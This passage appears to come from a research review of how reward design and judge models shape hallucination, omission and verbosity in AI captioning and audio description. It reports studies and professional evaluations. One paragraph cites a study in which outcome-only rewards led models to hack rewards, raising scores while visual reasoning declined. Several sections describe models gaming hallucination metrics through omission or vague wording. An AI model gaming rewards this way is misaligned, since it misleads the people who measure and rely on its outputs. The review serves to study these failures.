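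### A reward built from separate claims

Human corrections are expensive. *ClaimDiff-RL* automates a similar process with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The researchers started with Qwen3-VL-32B and first taught it to imitate long captions that Gemini had written for two million images. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images. For each caption the model writes, the judge receives the image and a reference caption, also by Gemini, and follows three steps:

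1. It lists the differences between the captions, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs.
2. It checks each difference against the image and decides whether the new caption, the reference, both or neither is right.
3. It labels each caption's errors by type and severity, where 1 is a matter of style, 2 is an omission and 3 is a false claim.

The reference suggests what to check, but the image decides who is right. By default, errors of the three severities have weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. Let D be the number of differences, E the weighted errors in the new caption, E_ref those in the reference, and W the largest weight. The researchers tested two rewards:

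- Relative: ½ − ½ × (E − E_ref)/(W × D), with the fraction limited to between −1 and 1.
- Actor-only: 1 − E/(W × D). The "actor" is the model in training.

If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward. This prevents a caption from earning the full reward by being too vague to contradict anything.

Suppose the judge compares the embellished description of the bus stop with the longer, accurate one. It finds that the embellished description makes a false claim about the pavement and an unsupported claim about the bus, and doesn't mention a grey bag. If it rates both claims as severity 3, E is 4.45 and W × D is 4.8, so the relative reward is 0.04 and the actor-only reward is 0.07. The brief description might have four omissions, giving rewards of 0.11 and 0.22, so both rewards penalise omissions heavily but invented details more.

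The weights also determine when guessing a detail is better than leaving it out. If the reference mentions the pavement, the penalty for leaving it out is 1.25. A right guess has no penalty and a wrong one has a penalty of 1.6, so the average penalty for guessing is 1.6 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of being right. This is lower than 1.25 when p is above 1 − 1.25/1.6, or about 22%. This rough calculation treats D as fixed and assumes that the judge catches every error.

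The researchers trained the model with three sets of weights, using the relative reward. The table shows their results on the 160-image test set described in the first section and adds the threshold from this calculation.

| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Guessing pays above | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
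| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the penalty for false claims rose relative to the penalty for omissions, the model made fewer false claims and left out more facts. Between the top and bottom rows, it made about two fewer false claims for every additional fact it left out. Only the penalty weights changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that the balance of penalties affects how much a captioning model invents. Some of the reduction may come from shorter captions, because the researchers deliberately count errors per caption without adjusting for length.

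The two rewards differ most in how they treat correct details that the reference doesn't mention. Under the relative reward, the judge can count such a detail as an omission from the reference, which raises the new caption's reward. By the same rough calculation, adding the detail raises the expected reward when it is more than 56% likely to be true. The actor-only reward gives very little credit for these details. In training, the relative reward accordingly produced the longest captions and kept the number of missing facts low, while the actor-only reward reduced false claims more.

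### An overall score that made captions shorter

Another result from the same experiment contradicts the expectation that judges encourage embellishment. The researchers also trained the model on a single score from 0 to 10, which Gemini gave to the whole caption. In one version Gemini saw the reference caption, and in the other it saw only the image and the new caption. In both versions, the reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter. The captions made fewer false claims but left out more facts, especially when Gemini didn't see the reference.

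Results on Capability, a public captioning benchmark, also suggest that these captions lost useful content. The scores are F1, which combines accuracy and coverage.

| Training | Average | Objects | Numbers of objects | Named characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 81.2 | 44.1 | 44.5 |
| Overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 79.8 | 37.0 | 38.9 |
| Overall score, without reference | 65.8 | 74.8 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
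| Actor-only | 69.3 | 79.5 | 45.6 | 44.0 |
| Relative | 71.5 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 43.1 |

The break-even rule from the first section can explain why captions shrank, because doubtful details lower the expected score when the judge catches most false claims. The judge, Gemini, could see the image, and human auditors agreed with 87% of the roughly 300 test-set labels they checked. For the overall score, it was instructed to penalise hallucination more than omission and not to reward length or flowery style. Suppose the penalty for a false claim is three times the credit for a detail. If the judge catches 90% of false claims, adding a detail raises the expected score only when the detail is more than 72% likely to be true. If the judge catches only 20%, adding any detail that might be true raises the expected score.

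The rule may also explain why captions shrank most when the judge had no human reference caption. When Gemini assessed one trained model's captions without the reference, it found 0.44 missing facts per caption instead of 0.80, and 0.97 false claims instead of 1.52. It overlooked more of both, but the effect was proportionally larger for missing facts. If a judge rarely notices missing facts, including them adds little to the model's reward.

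This result is compatible with the evidence that raters favour detail, because those raters often missed errors and some were told to value detail, whereas Gemini's instructions put accuracy first. Training with a capable judge that puts accuracy first can make a model say too little, much as rewarding only grounding did for written answers. The researchers didn't test a judge that was told to reward richness, or one that couldn't see the image.

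Gemini also judged the test set, so the trained models may have learned Gemini's particular preferences. GPT-5.2's counts of false claims in individual captions correlated moderately with Gemini's (0.54), and its counts of missing facts correlated more weakly (0.33). This comparison didn't include the models trained on an overall score.

Training with the relative reward reduced invention, but 111 of the 160 captions still contained at least one false claim.

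Some evidence from other tasks supports the emphasis on checking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on questions about images and found that rewarding only the outcome led to severe reward hacking, where scores rose while visual reasoning got worse. Larger models did this less, but size alone did not prevent it.

### Penalties for expressing doubt

A captioning model can also avoid errors by refusing to commit itself. "The pavement is wet or dry" is never false. *ClaimDiff-RL* discourages this in two ways. The judge counts a hedge as an error if the image settles the matter, but can accept it if the image is ambiguous. A separate formula then counts hedging expressions, including "possibly", "seems", "might be", "around" and "hard to tell". It allows one for every 90 words and multiplies the reward by

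exp(−0.1 × number of hedges above the allowance).

A 225-word caption can therefore have two hedges without penalty. With four, it keeps about 82% of its reward, and with seven, about 61%.

The judge's rule makes an exception for warranted doubt, but the formula doesn't, because it only counts words. If a caption has used up its allowance and then adds, "Perhaps her bus is late," deleting "perhaps" would avoid the formula's penalty but turn an honest guess into confabulation. The judge might still penalise the unhedged claim, since "context overreach" is one of its suggested error types.

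With the formula, hedges fell from 1.75% of the words to 0.89%, or from about four to about two in a 250-word caption. False claims fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. So the model doesn't seem to have replaced its hedges with claims that the image contradicts. But the test counts only such claims as hallucinations, and therefore can't show whether the model became overconfident about things the image leaves open. For example, "her bus is late" and "perhaps her bus is late" would get the same result.

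A model can sometimes avoid this problem by using a more general term, as audio describers do when they can't confirm "parsley" and say "herbs". The formula doesn't penalise "herbs", and the judge should object only if the image clearly shows which herb it is.

### Rewarding captions that answer questions

CapRL, a captioning model from 2025, was trained using a language model that answers multiple-choice questions about an image from the caption alone, without seeing the image. The more questions the language model gets right, the more reward the caption earns, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the caption. *CapRL++* (2026), which extends the method to video, argues for this design because judge models have biases that can encourage captions to be too wordy or too brief, whereas a good description should convey what is in the image to someone who can't see it.

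This reward doesn't directly penalize a false detail that none of the questions cover. The captioning model also isn't given the questions in advance, so the reward encourages it to mention anything they might cover. If the model is unsure of a detail, a plausible guess may lead to a correct answer, as in an exam that doesn't deduct points for mistakes.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CCCaption* that CapRL's reward increases hallucination for this reason. Their method keeps a reward for answering questions, which they call completeness, and adds one for correctness. To measure correctness, it splits the caption into claims, has a vision-language model rate how well the image supports each one, and averages the ratings. The table compares both models with the ones they started from. For the last column, a judge model compared each model's captions with those of three other models,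 and a higher score means more wins.

| Model | Correctness | Questions answered from captions | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67.77 | 45.77 | −6.89 |
| CapRL-3B | 66.91 | 51.07 | 17.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 70.19 | 50.05 | 41.39 |
| CCCaption-2B | 70.57 | 52.80 | 46.39 |

CapRL's captions were 0.86 points less correct than those of its starting model, while CCCaption's were 0.38 points more correct. Both changes are in the direction that fits the argument, but they are small. CapRL's correctness fell on seven of the nine datasets, while CCCaption's rose on six, fell on two and stayed level on one. CapRL's captions also answered 5.3 points more questions and won many more comparisons, so the judge evidently gave more weight to the added content than to the slight loss of accuracy.

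CapRL and CCCaption had different starting models and training questions, so the correctness reward may not explain the difference between them. Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone, which is a fairer test. They report the results for charts and for images containing text.

| Reward | Charts: correctness | Charts: questions answered | Text: correctness | Text: questions answered |
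|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.53 | 71.00 | 82.32 | 50.16 |
| Completeness only | 65.84 | 74.56 | 81.93 | 47.90 |
| Correctness only | 68.11 | 71.60 | 83.55 | 40.45 |
| Both | 66.72 | 75.12 | 83.09 | 55.34 |

Rewarding completeness alone made captions 1.3 points more correct on charts and 0.4 points less correct on images with text. This gives little support to the claim that rewarding completeness makes a model invent more. Rewarding correctness alone carried a clearer risk of leaving out information, as it reduced the questions answered about images with text by almost ten points.

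Although correctness had 95% of the weight in the combined reward, it had only a small effect on accuracy, possibly because the checker was weak. Tang and colleagues checked the captions with Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model they were training, and had it assess at most five claims per caption. Such a checker may well misread an image in the same way as the model that wrote the caption.

### Preference pairs that teach brevity

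Training on pairs of captions can reduce hallucination just by making the model write less, if the preferred captions are shorter than the rejected ones. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, found this problem in their data. They had models generate accurate and inaccurate captions of the same image, using a true or misleading hint about which objects were present. In their basic method, only one caption in each pair came from a prompt with a hint. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the preferred captions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. When they trained the model only on these pairs, its captions became more than 70% shorter.

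The researchers matched the caption lengths in two ways. In the first, both prompts contained a hint, and preferred captions averaged 106 tokens while rejected ones averaged 103. In the second, they took one of the model's own descriptions, replaced a sentence with a false statement that an absent object was visible, and had the model continue from there. They usually replaced a later sentence, where models tend to invent more anyway. With this method, the averages were 173 tokens for preferred captions and 172 for rejected ones.

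The final training data drew its description pairs equally from all three methods, so a third still came from the method with the length gap. Qwen2-VL-7B's results suggest that this gap may have had an effect. After training, the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 37.8% to 23.4%, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell only from 6.6% to 5.9%. Shorter captions would produce this pattern because they mention fewer objects, even if each one is almost as likely to be absent.

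For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with invented objects fell from 53% to 12%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 13.9% to 3.1%. Both are drops of about 77%. Mentioning fewer objects can't explain this by itself, though the model could have lowered both figures by leaving out the objects that are hardest to recognise. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) warns that CHAIR scores depend heavily on caption length, and also reports how many of the objects actually in the image the captions mention. Without such a figure, a low hallucination score may partly reflect omission.

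A model can also lower its hallucination score by denying things that are there. Khayatan and colleagues tested models with questions such as "What is the color of the chair?" when there was no chair. After training, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 71% of these false assumptions on one benchmark, up from 0.5%. But when the object was in the image, the share of answers that accepted its presence fell from 100% to 76%.

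### When captions train other models

Developers increasingly use generated captions to train other models, so researchers can test in practice whether omission or invention does more harm. In *CAPEval*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected captions from ten captioning models and trained other models on them, changing only the source of the captions. They trained some to understand images and others to generate them from text.

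Liu and colleagues illustrate the choice between precision and coverage with an image that contains ten facts. One caption mentions nine but gets two wrong, so its precision is 78% and its coverage is 70%. Another mentions five and gets them all right, so its precision is 100% and its coverage is 50%. They found that coverage was more closely associated with how well the trained models understood images, and precision with how well they generated them.

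The difference makes sense for image generation, because a model trained on a picture of dry pavement captioned "the pavement is wet" learns the wrong appearance for "wet". For a model that learns to interpret images, the many correct details in a long caption may outweigh a few errors. But these correlations come from only ten captioning models, which also differ in ways other than coverage and precision.

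If the finding holds, developers have a reason besides raters' tastes to prefer detailed captions. A developer who chooses a captioning model by how well its captions work for training other models to understand images would tend to favor captions that cover more of the image, even if they also contained more false claims.

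## How professionals judge AI descriptions in use

Studies of how models such as GPT-4o and Gemini describe films and videos can show which errors people find when they judge the descriptions by professional norms, and whether those are the errors that rewarding rich detail would produce. They can't show that a reward made the models invent anything, because nobody outside the companies that make them knows exactly which rewards shaped them.

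### Errors in film descriptions

In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) had two professional describers assess scripts for German and Italian films. Both work for SWISS TXT, a subsidiary of the Swiss public broadcaster, and each judged one language. They didn't know where a description came from, or that some were by human colleagues. The study used five films, apparently per language, since it lists eight titles. Each describer judged 240 descriptions from each of three sources (a professional and two AI systems), covering the same moments.

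The AI systems worked in two stages:

1. A video model wrote a dense English description of the shots, helped by software that matched faces to photographs of the actors.
2. A language model condensed this into German or Italian, following guidelines for that language and a word limit based on the time available.

One system used GPT-4o for both stages, and the other used two small open Qwen models. The describers watched each clip, rated every description from one to five stars, and marked errors using a set of 24 tags.

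In the results table, the row for false content adds up six of the tags: wrong action, wrong object, wrong character, an action attributed to the wrong person, content unrelated to the clip, and other inaccuracies. Generic words are ones like "someone" and "thing".

| | Human | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German** | | | |
| Errors per description | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| False-content errors per 100 descriptions | 6 | 53 | 81 |
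| Descriptions with one or two stars | 3% | 56% | 72% |
| Length relative to human script | 1 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| Generic words per 100 words | 0.7 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| **Italian** | | | |
| Errors per description | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| False-content errors per 100 descriptions | 8 | 78 | 120 |
| Descriptions with one or two stars | 8% | 65% | 77% |
| Length relative to human script | 1 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| Generic words per 100 words | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

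The German figures for human work leave out 32 passages that translated foreign dialogue and weren't descriptions at all.

Rios and colleagues conclude that human describers mostly made mistakes of grammar or fluency, while the AI systems often misreported what happened. Their breakdown supports only part of this. Grammar and fluency mistakes account for about a third of the human errors in each language. In German, false content makes up a similar share of the errors for humans (44%) and GPT-4o (49%). The professionals made far fewer mistakes of every sort, with about one false-content error for every 17 German descriptions, compared with one for every two from GPT-4o.

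Length can't explain that gap, because GPT-4o's scripts were shorter than the human ones in both languages. The AI scripts also used generic words at least four times as often, and the describers sometimes marked them down for being too vague to be useful, as in "she holds an object". A model that can't recognize what a character is holding may write "object" in one sentence and guess wrongly in the next. Poor recognition would therefore explain both the vagueness and the wrong guesses, while a learned tendency to add detail would explain only the wrong guesses.

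Tags closer to what people usually mean by embellishment were less common. The describers marked 22 of GPT-4o's 240 German descriptions and 19 of its Italian ones as containing something irrelevant. They tagged GPT-4o for subjective wording, such as calling a kitchen "a mess" instead of mentioning stacks of dirty dishes, twice in German and 28 times in Italian.

The describers also marked down false content heavily, whereas the crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's experiment rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. In German, descriptions with a wrong action scored 1.73 stars lower on average than those without one. The gap for missing content was 0.77 stars. These figures are rough, because a description with one error often has others. Still, a reward based on judgements like the describers' would encourage a model to leave out actions it is likely to get wrong.

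Each language had only one describer, so the higher error counts in Italian may partly reflect a stricter judge. The Italian describer never gave five stars, even to human work. When the describers rated some clips a second time, their stars agreed well with their first ratings (0.72 in Italian and 0.80 in German on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their error tags were less stable. Agreement on "wrong action" was only 0.26 in Italian and 0.45 in German, so the count for any single tag is uncertain. Newer models have replaced both AI systems, so the figures are weak evidence of current error rates.

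### Superfluous detail

Accurate detail can also be a fault. In *ADx3*, Do, Barajas and colleagues (2026) asked seven accessibility consultants to rate AI descriptions of ten YouTube videos, including film trailers, a pickle recipe and a children's lesson about eagles. Three models described each video, and the consultants scored each description from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The table gives the average scores for three of the criteria.

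| Criterion | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective language | 4.41 | 4.56 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| Choice of important details | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.76 |

All three models scored highest on objectivity, and among the content criteria they scored lowest on choosing what to mention. The consultants complained of "superfluous description" and of narration that repeated what listeners could work out from the dialogue. They didn't rate any human descriptions, so these scores can't show how far the models fall short of professionals.

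The models over-described despite instructions not to. An experienced describer said earlier drafts, made without those instructions, resembled the work of trainees who "try to do too much", and the consultants later made the same comparison with beginners. Those beginners weren't trained by a reward model, so describing everything in view may just be what a describer does before learning to select. The same habit in a model therefore isn't specific evidence of preference training.

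One consultant then edited four of the drafts, and her changes show that length and vividness were not in themselves the problem. In the model's description of a *Frozen* trailer, Sven the reindeer jumps playfully and lands beside Olaf the snowman, who looks at the fur in his hand and "seems concerned". The consultant wrote "Sven hops like a puppy", then described Olaf scratching his head and added "Fur tickles Olaf's nose." Her version is more vivid and uses 14 words instead of 22. It also drops the guess about Olaf's state of mind, although "tickles" is a small inference too.

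The consultant lengthened the model's description of the pickle recipe from 40 words to 56. The model had mentioned the ingredients, a jar filling with brine, and a lid "indicating it's ready for storage". She cut the inference about storage and added the tongs, the funnel and the order of the steps, which a listener would need to make pickles. For a documentary about Jane Goodall's work at Gombe, she deleted accurate lines about baboons and a chimpanzee because the lines interrupted Goodall's narration, which already evoked the forest. A scoring rule that counts supported claims would have credited them.

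### Interpretation that users have to remove

Blind people also write audio description, and some now use AI models to learn what a video shows. In *ADCanvas*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 blind or low-vision creators a tool for writing descriptions with Gemini 2.5. The creators could have it draft a whole script, or ask it questions about a scene and write the script themselves.

Several of them wanted a lot of detail at first. One said he got as much as possible and then filtered out what wasn't important. He gave the model the same command twice, to describe a scene in as much detail as possible. The first answer mentioned a man's curly dark hair, his stubble and his "sorrowful grimace". The second kept these and added a furrowed brow and a mouth turned slightly down. The added details were at least visible evidence of an emotion, which describers prefer to a label for it.

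Another participant complained that the model produced "a lot of fluff", by which she meant interpretive language. Its summary of a short film described a man "reluctantly" switching off his alarm, "groggy and sullen" until his mood brightened. When she asked for a summary that made no assumptions about his feelings, the model described an alarm ringing and the man sitting up and putting on slippers designed to look like faces.

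So the model could report events plainly, but didn't do so until she asked. It might have learned to add moods to summaries from preference training, or from the many film summaries in its pretraining data that do the same. To find out which, researchers would have to compare its summaries from before and after preference training.

One participant used the word "fluff," but not everyone in the group wanted less interpretation. A professional quality controller considered ethnicity "crucially important" to a description, but the model refused to infer it. He got a partial answer by asking about skin tone. He also questions specific details when he reviews other people's scripts. If a writer mentions a cashmere sweater, he asks why it isn't just a sweater, because "cashmere" may hint at the character's class. He would remove the word only if the script conveyed that hint elsewhere.

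Some participants checked where a claim had come from. A draft for a baking video described "optional" chocolate chips going into the batter, and one man asked how a picture could show that something was optional. The words "chocolate chips optional" were on the screen, so he rewrote the line to make clear that it was quoting text. Another participant asked how a cake had been baked, and the model answered that it was microwaved for 50 to 60 seconds at 1000 watts. When he asked whether a microwave was visible, the model answered that it wasn't, and that the instruction appeared as text shortly afterwards. On-screen text supported both claims, but the model hadn't identified it as the source at first.

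Li and colleagues found false information in 4 of the model's 68 answers to questions about the videos, or 6%. They didn't assess how complete or detailed the descriptions were, and the figure doesn't cover the scripts that the model drafted. The creators' own checks mostly consisted of asking the same model again, and it may repeat its mistake.

### Close to human work, according to listeners

The most favourable result for AI comes from Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*. They commissioned professional teams, each made up of one sighted and one blind writer, to describe 433 YouTube videos. Seven blind or low-vision people each listened to four videos twice, once with the professional description and once with one by Gemini 2.5 Flash, without knowing which was which.

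The seven listeners preferred the professional version in 15 of 28 comparisons and the AI version in 13. Average ratings were high for both. The professional versions scored slightly higher on all eight questions, but the difference was statistically significant only for overall satisfaction and perceived accuracy. With so few listeners and eight questions, even those two results are weak evidence. The video player may also have put the AI at a disadvantage, because it cut off any description still running when someone in the video began to speak.

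Several listeners liked the AI's denser detail in travel and action videos but preferred the more concise professional style in vlogs with a lot of talk. Venugopalan and colleagues note that listeners who can't see a video judge accuracy by whether the narration is plausible and consistent, so their accuracy ratings should be interpreted with caution. Eight sighted raters, who could check the narration against the video, also scored Gemini's accuracy close to the professionals'.

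The amount of description Gemini produced depended heavily on its instructions. Professional descriptions filled 61% of the time when nobody was speaking. The table compares this with Gemini's results under four prompts.

| Description | Share of available silence filled | Seconds of talking over speech, per video |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 61% | 7.5 |
| Gemini, simple request | 41% | 15.1 |
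| Gemini, professional guidelines | 123% | 59.2 |
| Gemini, guidelines and transcript | 83% | 21.3 |
| Gemini, guidelines, transcript and word limits | 78% | 12.8 |

The guidelines required the model to prioritise key visuals and stay objective, but also to read out on-screen text word for word. With them, the same model, with no change to its training, produced three times as much speech as with the simple request, too much to fit in the silences. Anyone who saw only the script produced with the guidelines might blame its length on a reward for verbosity, when the prompt was responsible.

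Newer models don't always fill more of the silence. On a separate set of test videos with the strictest prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash filled 74% of it, while its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, filled 45%. Qwen-3.5-Omni-Flash, another recent model, filled 94%.

Venugopalan and colleagues also built automatic measures, one of which can count a professional's detail against her. It tests whether a description concentrates on what matters by having a judge model compare it with a list of the video's important events, compiled by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's own descriptions scored 0.76 on this measure and the professional ones 0.73. The researchers explain that the list leaves out small actions that human describers noticed, such as a truck braking, so the professionals got no credit for them. Gemini could also get credit for an error if it misread a scene the same way in both the list and its description.

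Another measure uses a judge model that watches the video and rates the description on four qualities. Its score for descriptiveness, which the researchers define as vivid and relevant visual detail, had a correlation of 0.58 with the blind listeners' ratings of descriptiveness. For accuracy the correlation was 0.24, which could easily be due to chance with so few ratings. If a developer used this judge to train a model for these listeners, the judge's descriptiveness score would be a better guide to their opinions than its accuracy score. But the listeners couldn't check accuracy against the picture, so the judge may be correct when it disagrees with them about accuracy.

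### Non-interpretation as a score out of five

To reward a model for following describers' norms, developers need a judge that can apply those norms to large numbers of descriptions. Several of the *ADx3* researchers have tested whether AI models could do this. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (Do, Barajas and colleagues, 2026) turned professional guidance into six scales, including one for "Objectivity & Non-Interpretation". A description scores 5 if it states only visible facts, 3 if interpretive language noticeably affects its neutrality, and 1 if such language seriously interferes with the story.

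Accuracy has a separate scale, so a false statement in neutral language can still get full marks for objectivity. Another scale rates the choice of details and rewards reasonable inferences, so "a boy in a soccer uniform" scores higher than "a boy in a red jersey and tall socks". A model trained on the total score would have to learn which inferences count as helpful context and which as interpretation, and human describers don't fully agree on that.

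The researchers used the same ten videos as in *ADx3*, each with one description by a volunteer and two by AI models. Three experts rated all 30, and their majority or median score became the reference. Then 25 other people, most of them graduate students without experience of audio description, and 19 AI models rated the same descriptions. A rating earned

- 2 points if it matched the experts' score;
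- 1 point if it was one step away;
- 0 points if it was further away.

A statistical model called the partial credit model used these points to estimate how able each rater was and how hard each description was to rate, both on one scale. Unlike a simple average, it distinguishes a rater who did badly on hard descriptions from one who did badly on easy ones.

The people matched the experts slightly better than the AI models did on most of the six scales, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. The AI models were not behind on objectivity, though doing well on that scale means less because it was the content scale that least clearly distinguished good raters from poor ones.

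The points system can make a cautious rater look more skilled than they are. Someone who gave every description a 4 would earn at least one point whenever the experts had given 3, 4 or 5. The *ADx3* consultants' average scores for objectivity were all above 4.4, so a rater could score fairly well on objectivity without noticing any interpretation. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot always distinguish expertise from hedging towards the middle.

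A model can give the same score as the experts for a reason that doesn't fit the score. Describing a clip from the comedy *Elf*, a volunteer wrote that a character "looks extremely shocked" and explained why he was having flashbacks. The experts gave the description 3 for objectivity. One human rater gave it 2 and pointed to both of those faults. The model NVILA-15B matched the experts' 3, but it gave no examples and said the description was generally objective with "rare minor interpretive moments", which is almost word for word how the raters' guide defines a 4.

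Some explanations were false. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that a description need not have paused the video because the dialogue had gaps, but the dialogue in that clip had none. The judge, not the describer, made up this detail. Training on such a judge's scores would not catch the mistake, because the reward would include only the score, not the explanation.

Models that did well on other tasks were not always good judges either. For seven of the models, the researchers compared rating ability with scores on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on that test but were near the bottom as raters, while GPT-4o mini scored lowest and rated best. Seven models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results show that developers should test a judge on the norms it will apply before using its ratings as a reward.
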